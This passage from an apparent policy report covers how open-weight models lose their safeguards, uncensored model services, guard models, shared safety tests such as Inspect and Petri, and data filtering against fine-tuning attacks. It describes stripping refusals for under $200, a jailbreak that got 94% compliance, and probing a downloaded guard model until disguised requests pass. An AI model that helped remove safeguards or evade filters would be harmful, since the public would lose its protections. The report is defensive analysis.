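Hugging Face had 2.43 million public models in January 2026, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. The altered originals, copies and blends that 10a Labs found equal about 0.5% of that total.

Altered models seem to make up an even smaller share of downloads. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of them, but had no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. A single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million. In October 2025 Hugging Face counted 36.45 billion downloads for its 50 most popular publishers, about 850 times Sokhansanj's total for altered models.

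These comparisons make altered models look rarer than they are, because the totals include models for images, speech and search, most of which have no refusals to remove. Qwen's derivatives are a better comparison. In early 2026, people uploaded between 879 and 1,077 altered models and copies a month. About half were based on Chinese models, and 80% of those on Qwen, which gives roughly 300 to 440 altered Qwen models a month. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives of all kinds a day, or about 5,500 to 6,400 a month. So about 5% to 8% of new Qwen derivatives had their safeguards removed on purpose. This estimate is rough because it combines two counts made in different ways, but it is at least ten times the share for the whole platform.

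Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A company's server may download the same model every time it starts, while someone who downloads an altered model once can use it offline for years.

### Classification errors and legitimate uses

No human checked GPT-5's classifications in the 10a Labs study, and the company didn't measure how many were wrong. Lin and colleagues tested simpler methods on models whose status they already knew. Keyword matching was right 74% of the time, and an older language model that read the models' descriptions was right 85% of the time. GPT-5 is probably more accurate, but even a 10% error rate would mean that more than 1,000 of the repositories it accepted were misclassified.

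Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", so the totals may include harmless models for writing dialogue. Keyword searches also miss altered models whose makers don't advertise the changes. The growth figures are probably more reliable than the totals, unless people have started labelling altered models more clearly.

It is even harder to judge what people do with the models. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model without safeguards. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could have both legitimate and harmful uses. It had no category for harmless applications, so a novelist's writing assistant would count as ambiguous. The malicious category included hacking and fraud tools but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which might cover legal sexual fiction.

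General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Ninety-two applications were for sexual role-play or stories, and nine were dedicated malware generators. Most of the applications probably have few users, since they averaged about seven stars each on GitHub, where users can star projects they like.

A security researcher may need a model that will write an attack to test a defence. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, the head of an AI security company says unrestricted models can also help catch criminals, and a counterterrorism researcher says police might use them to simulate attacks. NPR also describes a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls, and a member of an extremist chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an unrestricted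 model. These are anecdotes, and figures on how people use these models will be hard to get because developers can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

The supply of altered models doesn't seem to limit the number of applications. Programmers were publishing about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the removal program appeared, as models became easier to install and run. About 30% of the applications use a single family of altered models. A criminal needs only one model that works, so four times as many altered models need not mean four times the harm. Automation may matter more for speed than for numbers, if it means that an altered version of each new model appears within days of its release.

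### Selling fewer restrictions

Some companies advertise a lack of safeguards as a feature. Venice.ai runs a marketplace with 144 models for text, images, video and audio. Its customers can choose well-known models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or models that Venice advertises as uncensored. According to 10a Labs, Venice commissioned one of its uncensored models from a developer known for removing safeguards, who based it on a Mistral model. Venice reported that this model refused only 2.2% of requests. Other people then made 73 copies of it on Hugging Face.

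Venice took a free open-weight model, paid someone to remove its safeguards, and used the low refusal rate to attract customers who could have bought a mainstream model in the same place. This is direct evidence for part of the racing hypothesis.

It is less clear how much customers will pay for fewer restrictions. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its basic uncensored text model, a tenth of the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Capability seems to be worth much more to customers than fewer restrictions, but the Venice model is also far smaller and cheaper to run. A better test would compare the price of the same model with and without safeguards on one service.

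Venice is not the only such company. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services based on language models, found two that "explicitly promote their lack of censorship". Lin and colleagues later found 52 web services running on unrestricted models, for purposes ranging from erotic stories to malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If all 14,000 paid, the service would take in about $280,000 a month, and the cost of removing a model's safeguards would be small by comparison.

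Licences don't prevent this. Lin and colleagues found that these services breached the licence terms of at least a quarter of the open models they used. To enforce those terms, a publisher would have to find the service and take legal action against an operator who may be anonymous or in another country.

### Do ordinary businesses keep the safeguards?

There seems to be no public survey or audit of how many businesses keep the safeguards in the open-weight models they use. The security worries reported in Mozilla's survey don't show whether developers kept a model's safeguards.

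Indirect evidence suggests that few businesses remove safeguards on purpose. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one model with deliberately weakened safeguards among the 529 on OpenRouter, where companies serve open models to paying customers.

*Silent Brothers*, a scan by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, is the closest thing to an audit of deployers. Over 293 days, it found 175,108 computers that ran open models and were reachable from the internet. At least 201 of them, or about one in 870, gave their models standard instructions to ignore safety restrictions. The true number is higher, because the scan captured only some of the instructions and did not test whether anybody had altered the weights. The sample also isn't typical of businesses, since about a third of the machines were on home or telecom networks and a careful company wouldn't leave its model open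 to strangers.

Most businesses have little reason to remove refusals. A travel agency gains nothing from a chatbot that will explain how to make explosives, and could be embarrassed by one. The exceptions are businesses such as security firms, or law firms that handle violent crimes. They might prefer an altered model because it refuses fewer legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

A business that keeps every safeguard in an open model may still have no content filter, and so less protection than a customer of a closed service. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting organised by Columbia University and Mozilla, most closed models reached through an API come with some safety mechanisms, such as content filters. A company that runs an open model has to choose, install and maintain its own, and the lack of standard tools makes this slower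 and more expensive.

For ordinary businesses, accidental weakening is probably a bigger problem than deliberate removal, particularly if they use a model that somebody else has fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* points out that such a business often doesn't know exactly how its supplier trained the model, but still has to decide whether to use, reject or repair it. The business could give the fine-tuned model and the original the same set of harmful requests and compare how often each refuses. But *SafeTune* warns that no single safety test is reliable on its own, so a model that passes one may still have lost safeguards that the test doesn't cover.

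## Do competitors adopt safety components that are given away?

A business that runs an open-weight model has to supply its own content filter. Several large developers give away filters called guard models, which screen another model's inputs or outputs. Competing developers have been more willing to build their own guard models than to use one another's. Tools for testing models have spread further. In internet software, where rivals have shared code for decades, some safety components and at least one disastrous flaw have spread to nearly every competitor.

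### How a guard model works

Meta built Llama Guard, released in December 2023, partly with safety data from a competitor, Anthropic. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team started with a small Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. For training data, they took users' opening messages from a dataset Anthropic had published, had another Llama model answer them, and asked Meta's own testers to label the messages and answers as safe or unsafe. This produced 13,997 labelled examples.

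For each check, the guard receives a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot, the conversation so far, and the format for its output. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The application sends the question to the guard, which labels it safe, and then passes it to the main model. The main model generates a reply suggesting that the user steal one from the zoo. The application then sends the whole conversation to the guard to check the reply. The guard labels it "unsafe" and adds the code for criminal planning, so the application can block the reply before the user sees it.

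The guard only supplies a label, and the software around it determines what happens next. An operator can also use the probability behind the label as a score and set the threshold for blocking at, say, 30% or 90%.

Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to consider only the categories on its list. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". A pharmacy's chatbot can therefore drop the category for controlled drugs without retraining the model. But an operator can just as easily delete a category because it blocks too many paying customers, and still truthfully say that the product uses Llama Guard. Mobileye's braking formula had the same weakness, since a company could keep the formula and loosen its settings.

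### Rivals wrote their own guards

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, in three sizes. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) criticises earlier guards for offering only two labels, safe and unsafe, even though services define harm differently. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find controversial examples, the team trained one strict and one lenient version of the guard and looked for texts that the two labelled differently. Another version checks a reply word by word as the main model writes it, and can stop a harmful answer partway through.

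In Qwen's tests on English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard had an average F1 score of 90.0, compared with 79.4 for Llama Guard 3. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed harms and false alarms. The 90.0 average uses whichever Qwen3Guard mode did better on each test. With one mode throughout, it drops to about 86, which is slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, another open guard, but still well above Llama Guard 3. On English replies, even the smallest Qwen3Guard averages about 82 in strict mode, compared with 70.7 for Llama Guard 3, which is 13 times its size.

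Newer guards aren't always better. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing guard, includes a multilingual test of replies on which Llama Guard 3 averaged 65.8 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 53.4. Meta (2025) advertised the newer version's ability to screen images as well, but a company that upgraded for that feature might have ended up with a worse text filter.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) presents two open-weight guard models that read a policy written by whoever deploys them and reason about whether a text breaks it. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and change it the next day without retraining the guard. OpenAI based the models on a tool it uses internally, so outside developers can get a version of a leading closed developer's own safeguard. However, OpenAI found that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands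 of labelled examples can still do better, and the reasoning takes time and computing power.

IBM, Nvidia and Google have also released guard models, and Google's ShieldGemma appears in Qwen's comparison. Developers have repeatedly spent money building these models when they could have downloaded a competitor's, possibly because they want different policies. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a category for false information about government actions, which a service outside China might define differently or not want at all.

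### Who uses the guards?

Cloud companies distribute Llama Guard. Nvidia offers version 4 as *llama-guard-4-12b*, and Cloudflare and Microsoft offer versions of Llama Guard 3. Availability doesn't mean that many customers use the guard, or that the companies use it for their own chatbots.

Nvidia also built a guard from Meta's technology. According to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, Nvidia started with the general-purpose Llama 3.1 model and trained it further, so it adopted Meta's free language model but did its own safety training. The guards may be converging on common categories, which would make it easier to replace one guard with another. Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* gives 13 categories based on a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

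OpenAI names four organisations that tested gpt-oss-safeguard before its release, and none is a leading AI developer. They are the chat platform Discord, the moderation company SafetyKit, the consultancy Tomoro, and ROOST, a non-profit that supports open tools for online safety.

The smallest guard has by far the most downloads. In mid-2026, Qwen's page on Hugging Face showed 1,334,225 downloads in a month for the smallest Qwen3Guard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* showed 5,595, and an unofficial mirror of the smaller *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* showed 59,013. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because its larger guard has about 200 times as many parameters as Qwen's smallest. Downloads are also only a rough guide to use.

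Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million monthly downloads in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, the model that the large guard might protect. That is over 500 times the later figure for the guard. Most people who run gpt-oss-120b evidently don't download the matching guard, though they could be using a smaller one or a filter from their cloud provider.

Running costs probably affect adoption. Cloudflare lists the guard model *llama-guard-3-8b* at $0.484 per million input tokens. Suppose a user sends 1,000 tokens and the main model replies with 500. The guard reads 1,000 tokens to check the question and 1,500 to check the reply in context, which costs about 0.12 cents. If the main model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the exchange itself costs 0.7 cents and screening adds 17%. At the prices DeepSeek charged for R1 in early 2025, the exchange would cost 0.16 cents and screening would add about 74%. The guard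 also has to read the list of forbidden categories, which adds a little more.

The cheaper the main model, the more expensive the same guard looks by comparison. A company that has switched to an open model to save money may be particularly reluctant to pay for a second model to guard it. Small guards reduce the added cost, and OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which texts need its slow internal guard. Even so, OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

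### Shared tests have spread further

A developer can adopt a test without changing the product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models, in May 2024. Researchers use it to give a model a task, which may take many steps and involve tools such as a web browser. Inspect then records what the model did and scores the result. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests.

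The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* gives the best evidence of adoption. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation unrelated to Baidu's Apollo, tried the institute's testing framework, Inspect, for three months and then abandoned its own. It said Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has built its platform on Inspect, and other governments' institutions also use it. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code.

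These organisations test models but don't sell them, so their choices don't show what competing developers do. The UK AI Security Institute said in an earlier announcement that the contributors included frontier labs, but didn't name any. A company that contributes code to Inspect probably uses it somewhere, though perhaps to test capabilities rather than safety.

Anthropic published Petri, a shared safety tool, in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. One test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) instructs the auditor to think of a clearly harmful request and disguise it, for instance as role-play. The judge then gives 1 for a clear refusal and up to 10 for concrete help. The researchers ran Petri on top of Inspect,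 another shared safety tool.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research, according to Anthropic. The closest a competitor has come to using Petri is a joint exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI, for which Anthropic adapted the auditing agents that preceded Petri. OpenAI's participation doesn't show that it uses Petri to decide whether to release a model.

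A developer may hesitate to evaluate its models with a rival's tool, especially if a rival's model is also the judge. The study that disguised harmful requests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others will regard the results as neutral. Apollo's partners, by contrast, still depend on Baidu for updates to the public code.

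Shared tests also have a weaker effect on safety than a shared filter would. A company can run Petri, find that its model deceives users, and release the model anyway. The test improves safety only if the company acts on the result or outsiders can run the same test and embarrass the company. Outsiders can do this more easily when the model's weights are open, because they don't need the developer's permission.

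### Do later open models match earlier ones?

If free safety components and published methods raised minimum safety standards, new open models should at least match the safety work in earlier ones. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of open models released in 2025 for such work. They examined the most popular model family from each of the ten developers with the most downloads on Hugging Face.

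| Safeguard | Model families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful training data, or similar work on data | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist removal of its safeguards | 0 of 10 |
| Testing how dangerous a tampered version could be | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. DeepSeek reported none of the five safeguards for R1, and Z.ai reported none for GLM-4.5. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have used a safeguard without writing about it. They also leave out guard models, and counting those would have improved the records of Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia. A missing entry also needn't mean carelessness, since good methods for some of these safeguards barely exist.

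Tests of DeepSeek's models support the same conclusion. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI used as a reference. Most of those American models were closed, so DeepSeek couldn't have copied them. But Llama Guard had been free for more than a year when R1 came out, and its availability didn't improve the refusals in R1's own weights.

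Kimi K3's safeguards also failed in government tests. Moonshot released the model almost a year after gpt-oss came out, and by then OpenAI had published both gpt-oss's weights and its method for testing dangerous misuse. Moonshot could have repeated the test, but it couldn't have copied gpt-oss's refusals into a different model the way openpilot's users copy the panda code.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed no tests of DeepSeek's R1 for help with biological or chemical weapons, and more than ten of Claude Opus 4. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and the American developer xAI, so weak safety work isn't limited to Chinese companies. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades involve judgement.

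The record improved somewhat in 2026. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because of its potential for misuse. Security partners first tested it under controlled conditions, then more users got access, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. None of the ten families from 2025 had reported a staged release. Z.ai co-wrote the document that praises this approach, so an outside account would be more convincing. Moonshot, another later entrant, also did more than its predecessors when it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro. Both companies acted as their models were becoming more dangerous.

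### Browsers built on a competitor's code

Google publishes most of the code for its Chrome browser as Chromium, and Microsoft Edge, Opera, Brave and Vivaldi all build on it. Chromium runs web pages in a sandbox, a process with so few privileges that a malicious page has trouble reaching the rest of the computer. In 2018 Google switched on site isolation, which puts pages from different websites in separate processes. This makes it harder for a malicious page to read data from a bank's page in the next tab.

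Microsoft got site isolation with the rest of the code when it moved Edge to Chromium in January 2020. Mozilla, which maintains its own browser engine, brought the same protection to ordinary Firefox users only in late 2021, after years of work. This contrast is the strongest support for the safety-floor hypothesis, since even one of the richest companies in the world got the protection from shared code.

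Google estimated in 2018 that site isolation increased Chrome's memory use by 10% to 13%, and people do complain about browsers that use too much memory. But to remove it, a rival browser company would have to alter the core of Chromium and maintain that change through every update. Its browser would then use slightly less memory but have a much worse reputation for security. Rivals instead compete on features like ad blocking and privacy protections, which they can add without changing the sandbox.

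When Google fixes a flaw in Chromium, the change usually appears in the public code before Chrome's users receive it, so attackers can study it and work out how to attack browsers that lack it. Google cut this delay for Chrome from about 35 days to about 15 by issuing security updates every two weeks, and moved to weekly updates in August 2023. Competitors that use Chromium must also add each fix to their own browsers, which delays it further for their users.

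On 25 March 2022 Google released a fix for a flaw that attackers were already using, and Microsoft released the fix for Edge the next day. But this was an emergency, and Microsoft has far more engineers than Vivaldi, so we can't infer from this case how long routine fixes take to reach users of smaller browsers.

Fixes can take a long time to reach products further downstream. Many desktop programs contain a copy of Chromium because they use Electron, a free kit for building programs with web technology. In October 2025 the security company OX Security reported that the current versions of Cursor and Windsurf, two competing AI code editors, contained at least 94 known Chromium flaws that Google had already fixed. Both editors are forks of Microsoft's VS Code, which is built on Electron, so a Chromium fix had to pass through Electron and VS Code to reach them. Their makers were also competing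 hard to add AI features, and users would notice a missing feature long before they noticed an old copy of Chromium.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. By 2014 it ran on a large share of web servers, including those of competing companies.

A version of OpenSSL released in March 2012 contained a mistake in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short piece of text and gives its length, and the second sends the text back. OpenSSL didn't check that the given length was correct. An attacker could send a single character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the character plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the secret key that protected the site. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon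 found the flaw independently, and it became public on 7 April 2014 under the name Heartbleed.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular sites with encrypted connections were vulnerable when the bug was announced. The range is wide because the researchers could not begin comprehensive scans until two days later, when many sites had already installed the fix. The internet company Netcraft put the share at 17.5% of all encrypted sites, or about half a million. The two estimates differ partly because Netcraft also counted small sites.

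Two days after the announcement, 11% of the popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable. Sites that installed the fix also needed a new secret key, because an attacker might already have taken the old one. Only about 10% of the sites known to have been vulnerable replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same key, which made the replacement pointless. When Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators of vulnerable servers, the rate of patching rose by 47%, apparently because some operators hadn't known they had a problem.

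OpenSSL had very little money for finding such mistakes. Steve Marquess, who ran its foundation, wrote after Heartbleed that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. The foundation also earned money from contracts, but only one person worked on the code full time. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars relied on that code, and each could leave its upkeep to the others, as in the example of the ten firms and the driving system.

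Later that month the Linux Foundation set up a joint fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million altogether. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit. The sums were trivial for the companies, which suggests that OpenSSL had lacked money because nobody had organised the payment.

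Two groups also forked the code. The developers of the operating system OpenBSD started LibreSSL and deleted large amounts of old code from it. Google started BoringSSL, which it uses in Chrome and Android but doesn't recommend to outsiders, because it may change at any time. In 2022, OpenSSL fixed two serious flaws in code it had added to version 3.0. The flaws didn't affect the forks. However, because the projects are now separate, each team must watch the others for fixes to the code they still share.

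### When every copy fails at once

Suppose ten companies run ten independent systems, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. The chance that all ten fail is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the companies instead run ten copies of one system with the same flaw, the chance that all ten fail together is 1%.

The average number of failures is 0.1 a year with or without sharing, and sharing raises the chance of a year with no failures from about 90% to 99%. Whether sharing is worse depends on how damage grows with the number of failures. If ten failures do ten times as much damage as one, the expected damage is the same either way. But failures can do more damage when they happen together. If one bank's website goes down, its customers can use another bank to make payments, but they can't if every bank's website is down. If damage grows with the square of the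 number of failures, the ten copies do about nine times as much expected damage as the ten independent systems.

By the same calculation, sharing is still better if the shared system is more than about nine times as reliable as those the companies would have built alone. That is plausible for a browser sandbox, since few companies could build one as good as Google's, but it was much less plausible for an encryption library with one full-time developer.

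Real systems are rarely fully independent. In September 2023, Google fixed a flaw in libwebp, a small library for displaying images. Mozilla had to fix Firefox too, because it used the same library despite having its own browser engine. Out-of-date software sometimes escapes a shared flaw. Servers that still ran OpenSSL versions from before 2012 were safe from Heartbleed, although they had other flaws.

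Tse and colleagues expect the same problem with AI, where a few open models support a large share of applications and a flaw in one could cause failures in many places at once. An attacker can also download a guard model such as Llama Guard, privately try thousands of disguised requests until one gets through, and then use that request on every service that relies on the same guard. The operator of a private filter would at least see the failed attempts. This attack is less rewarding when there are many competing guards, even though having so many looks wasteful.

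Developers who share a test can also all miss the same problem. If they all use Petri with the same judge model, and that model overlooks a certain kind of deception, each will conclude that its own models are free of it.

### Why Chromium's protections spread further than guard models

Chromium includes a sandbox, so a company that builds a browser on it has to do extra work only if it wants to remove the sandbox. A company that downloads an open-weight model has to do extra work to add a guard, and then has to pay to run the guard on every request. Chromium's site isolation also uses extra memory while the browser runs, but that memory is on users' devices, so the company doesn't pay for it.

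Inspect also saves its adopters work. Apollo Research gave up a system it had already built because the free one did more, and it would have done so even if it had no interest in safety. Developers don't need any other reason to adopt a component that makes their work easier.

Updates work best when one company controls installation. Microsoft sends fixes to Edge's users, usually without asking. OpenSSL's fix was available on the day of the announcement, but thousands of operators had to install it themselves. Guard models also depend on each operator to install updates. ROOST praises gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. That protects adopters if OpenAI loses interest, but it also means that nobody can withdraw a version with a serious flaw. Automatic updates have a different risk, because a bad update reaches everyone as fast as a fix does.

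The adopter also has to benefit from the component. A browser that lets criminals into its users' computers will lose those users, so browser companies want Google's fixes quickly. A guard that stops a chatbot from insulting customers similarly helps its operator keep them. A guard that stops a stranger from planning a burglary does little for the operator, but it still uses computing time and sometimes refuses harmless requests.

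## What makes a safety feature survive copying?

A safety feature survives copying if builders would lose more by removing it than by keeping it. A builder is anyone who adapts a shared system, from a driver who installs a fork to a company that sells a chatbot. Chromium's sandbox survives because a company that removed it would have to remove it again at every update. Builders often leave out a guard model because doing so saves money.

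Whether a safeguard survives copying depends more on the builder most determined to remove it than on the average builder. Suppose removing a safeguard costs $20,000 and would be worth $500 to each of 999 builders. None of them would pay for it alone. But if one more builder values the removal at $30,000 and publishes the result, the other 999 can download it for almost nothing.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

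A developer can try to make a safety feature hard to remove by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on ordinary text and others on text with most documents related to biological weapons removed.

The filter first searched each document for terms typical of research on dangerous pathogens. The strict version discarded every document with at least two such terms, or 8% to 9% of the total. In a less strict version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share discarded at that stage to about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

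The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about related biology to avoid working with real weapons instructions. Always picking the longest answer would have got 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering caused no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

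The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics. The safeguard withstood up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal handling of harmful material. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model to read invoices is therefore unlikely to restore the missing biology by accident.

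| Safeguard | What removal takes | What keeping it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guard model | Leaving it out | Computing time for every request |
| Trained refusals | Under $200 for one 70-billion-parameter model | Some refusals of legitimate requests |
| Unlearning after training | Several hundred training steps at most, in outside tests | Often some general knowledge and fluency |
| Filtered training data | More than 10,000 steps, plus suitable text | Knowledge of the filtered subject |

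Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. Suitable text is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used biology material and tests from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, though it also covered other subjects. They think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, are less confident that the difficulty of finding the text would stop anyone. Once one attacker has assembled the text or published a retrained model, everyone else can copy the result.

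Later work has made removal harder, at least in small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual words and phrases out of the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for their use in frontier models.

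However, the 7,000-fold figure is for training from scratch, and an attacker would start from the finished model. Against fine-tuning, Rathi and Radford's filter was about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical knowledge and also suppressed it during training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to the $100 attack, the computing would cost about $2,000. That would put off a hobbyist but not a company expecting to earn $280,000 a month from an unrestricted chatbot.

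### What filtering doesn't stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and let the models read each paper's abstract before answering. The filtered models answered well until circuit breaking was added, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This may matter less than it seems, since someone who already has the right paper could read it themselves. It matters more if a model can search thousands of papers and piece together what a novice would miss.

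Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory procedure, but can be rude or agree to a harmful request without special knowledge. So filtering can't replace trained refusals, even though refusals are much easier to remove.

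Results for larger models are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for narrow topics within them, and that OpenAI's researchers found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed or OpenAI used a weak form of it. Cybersecurity may be especially hard to filter, because attacking a program takes much the same knowledge as defending it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro, but the model could still write most of the exploits in the company's test.

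How much a builder loses by keeping the safeguard also depends on its business. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models of up to three billion parameters that learn from protein sequences. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but no worse at others. A company designing industrial enzymes would lose nothing by keeping that safeguard, but a vaccine developer would have a good reason to undo it and might publish its improved model.

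Driving software has no close equivalent, because steering a car takes the same skills whether or not the driver is watching. The nearest thing is a safety feature built into the car itself, which a fork of openpilot doesn't normally change. Since July 2026, for example, EU law has required every new car to have a system that warns distracted drivers. The warning system protects people from a fork with weak driver monitoring only if the car is new enough to have it and the driver heeds the warning.

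### Releasing in stages

In a staged release like that of GLM-5.3, the developer publishes the weights last. Until then, nobody else can strip the safeguards from the weights, and the developer can watch how people use the model and stop the release if something goes wrong.

The protection ends when the weights are released, so its value depends on what others can do before then. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, six weeks of early access could let the makers of browsers and operating systems find and fix many of those flaws before criminals can use the same model. Six weeks would do much less against a model that helps people make biological weapons, since countries can't stockpile vaccines that quickly.

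Weights shared for early access can also leak. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Some technical methods could let people try a model without possessing all of it. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model so that some of its layers stay on the developer's server. But the two parts must communicate for every word the model writes, which is slow, and attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Another method is to encrypt the weights so that they work only with the developer's help. In practice, this has worked only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading open models.

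A publisher that delays a release loses customers, particularly if a rival is about to release something similar. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards, and no release for more dangerous ones. Both measures are voluntary, so the developers most worried about falling behind competitors are the least likely to adopt them.

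### Licences, names and app stores

Once people have copies, a publisher can still try to discourage them from removing a safety feature. The simplest way is to forbid removal in the licence. The MIT and Apache licences don't, but some licences for open-weight models list prohibited uses and require anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same list.

Licence restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified model, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite. Enforcement also seems to be rare, and there is no well-known case of a publisher winning in court over a prohibited use of open weights. American courts have enforced open-source licences for ordinary software since at least 2008, when an appeals court ruled that breaking a licence's conditions could infringe copyright. But it is less clear that copyright protects model weights, since a computer produced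 the numbers.

A trademark is easier to enforce but protects only the name. In 2006 Mozilla objected when the makers of Debian, a version of Linux, distributed Firefox with changes that Mozilla hadn't approved. Debian kept its changes and called the browser Iceweasel for about ten years. A developer who removes driver monitoring from openpilot can also rename the software. Losing the name would hurt a company that sells to cautious customers who don't know it, but it hardly matters to a volunteer whose users choose the fork because it differs from the original.

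A name becomes much stronger when it comes with a valuable service, as Google has shown with Android, its phone software. Anyone can copy Android's open-source code, but a phone maker that wants to include Google's app store needs a licence from Google, and the phone has to pass Google's compatibility tests. A phone without the store is hard to sell in most countries, so most large manufacturers outside China take the tests. Amazon could leave the store off its Fire tablets because it had its own app store.

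Comma.ai uses the same combination of tests, trademark and services for openpilot forks, but its services are worth far less to users, and developers it bans can still copy fixes from the public code. Withholding fixes would be a bad idea anyway, because it would leave the least careful users with the oldest software.

A publisher strong enough to make rivals keep a safety feature can also impose other conditions on them. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for barring phone makers that wanted its apps from selling any devices running unapproved forks of Android. A court later cut the fine slightly but upheld that part of the decision. Google had argued that the rule prevented incompatible versions of Android. A dominant AI company that withheld a service from builders who removed its safeguards might face the same objection, though it would have a better defence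 if it applied published safety tests equally to everyone.

### Taking copies down

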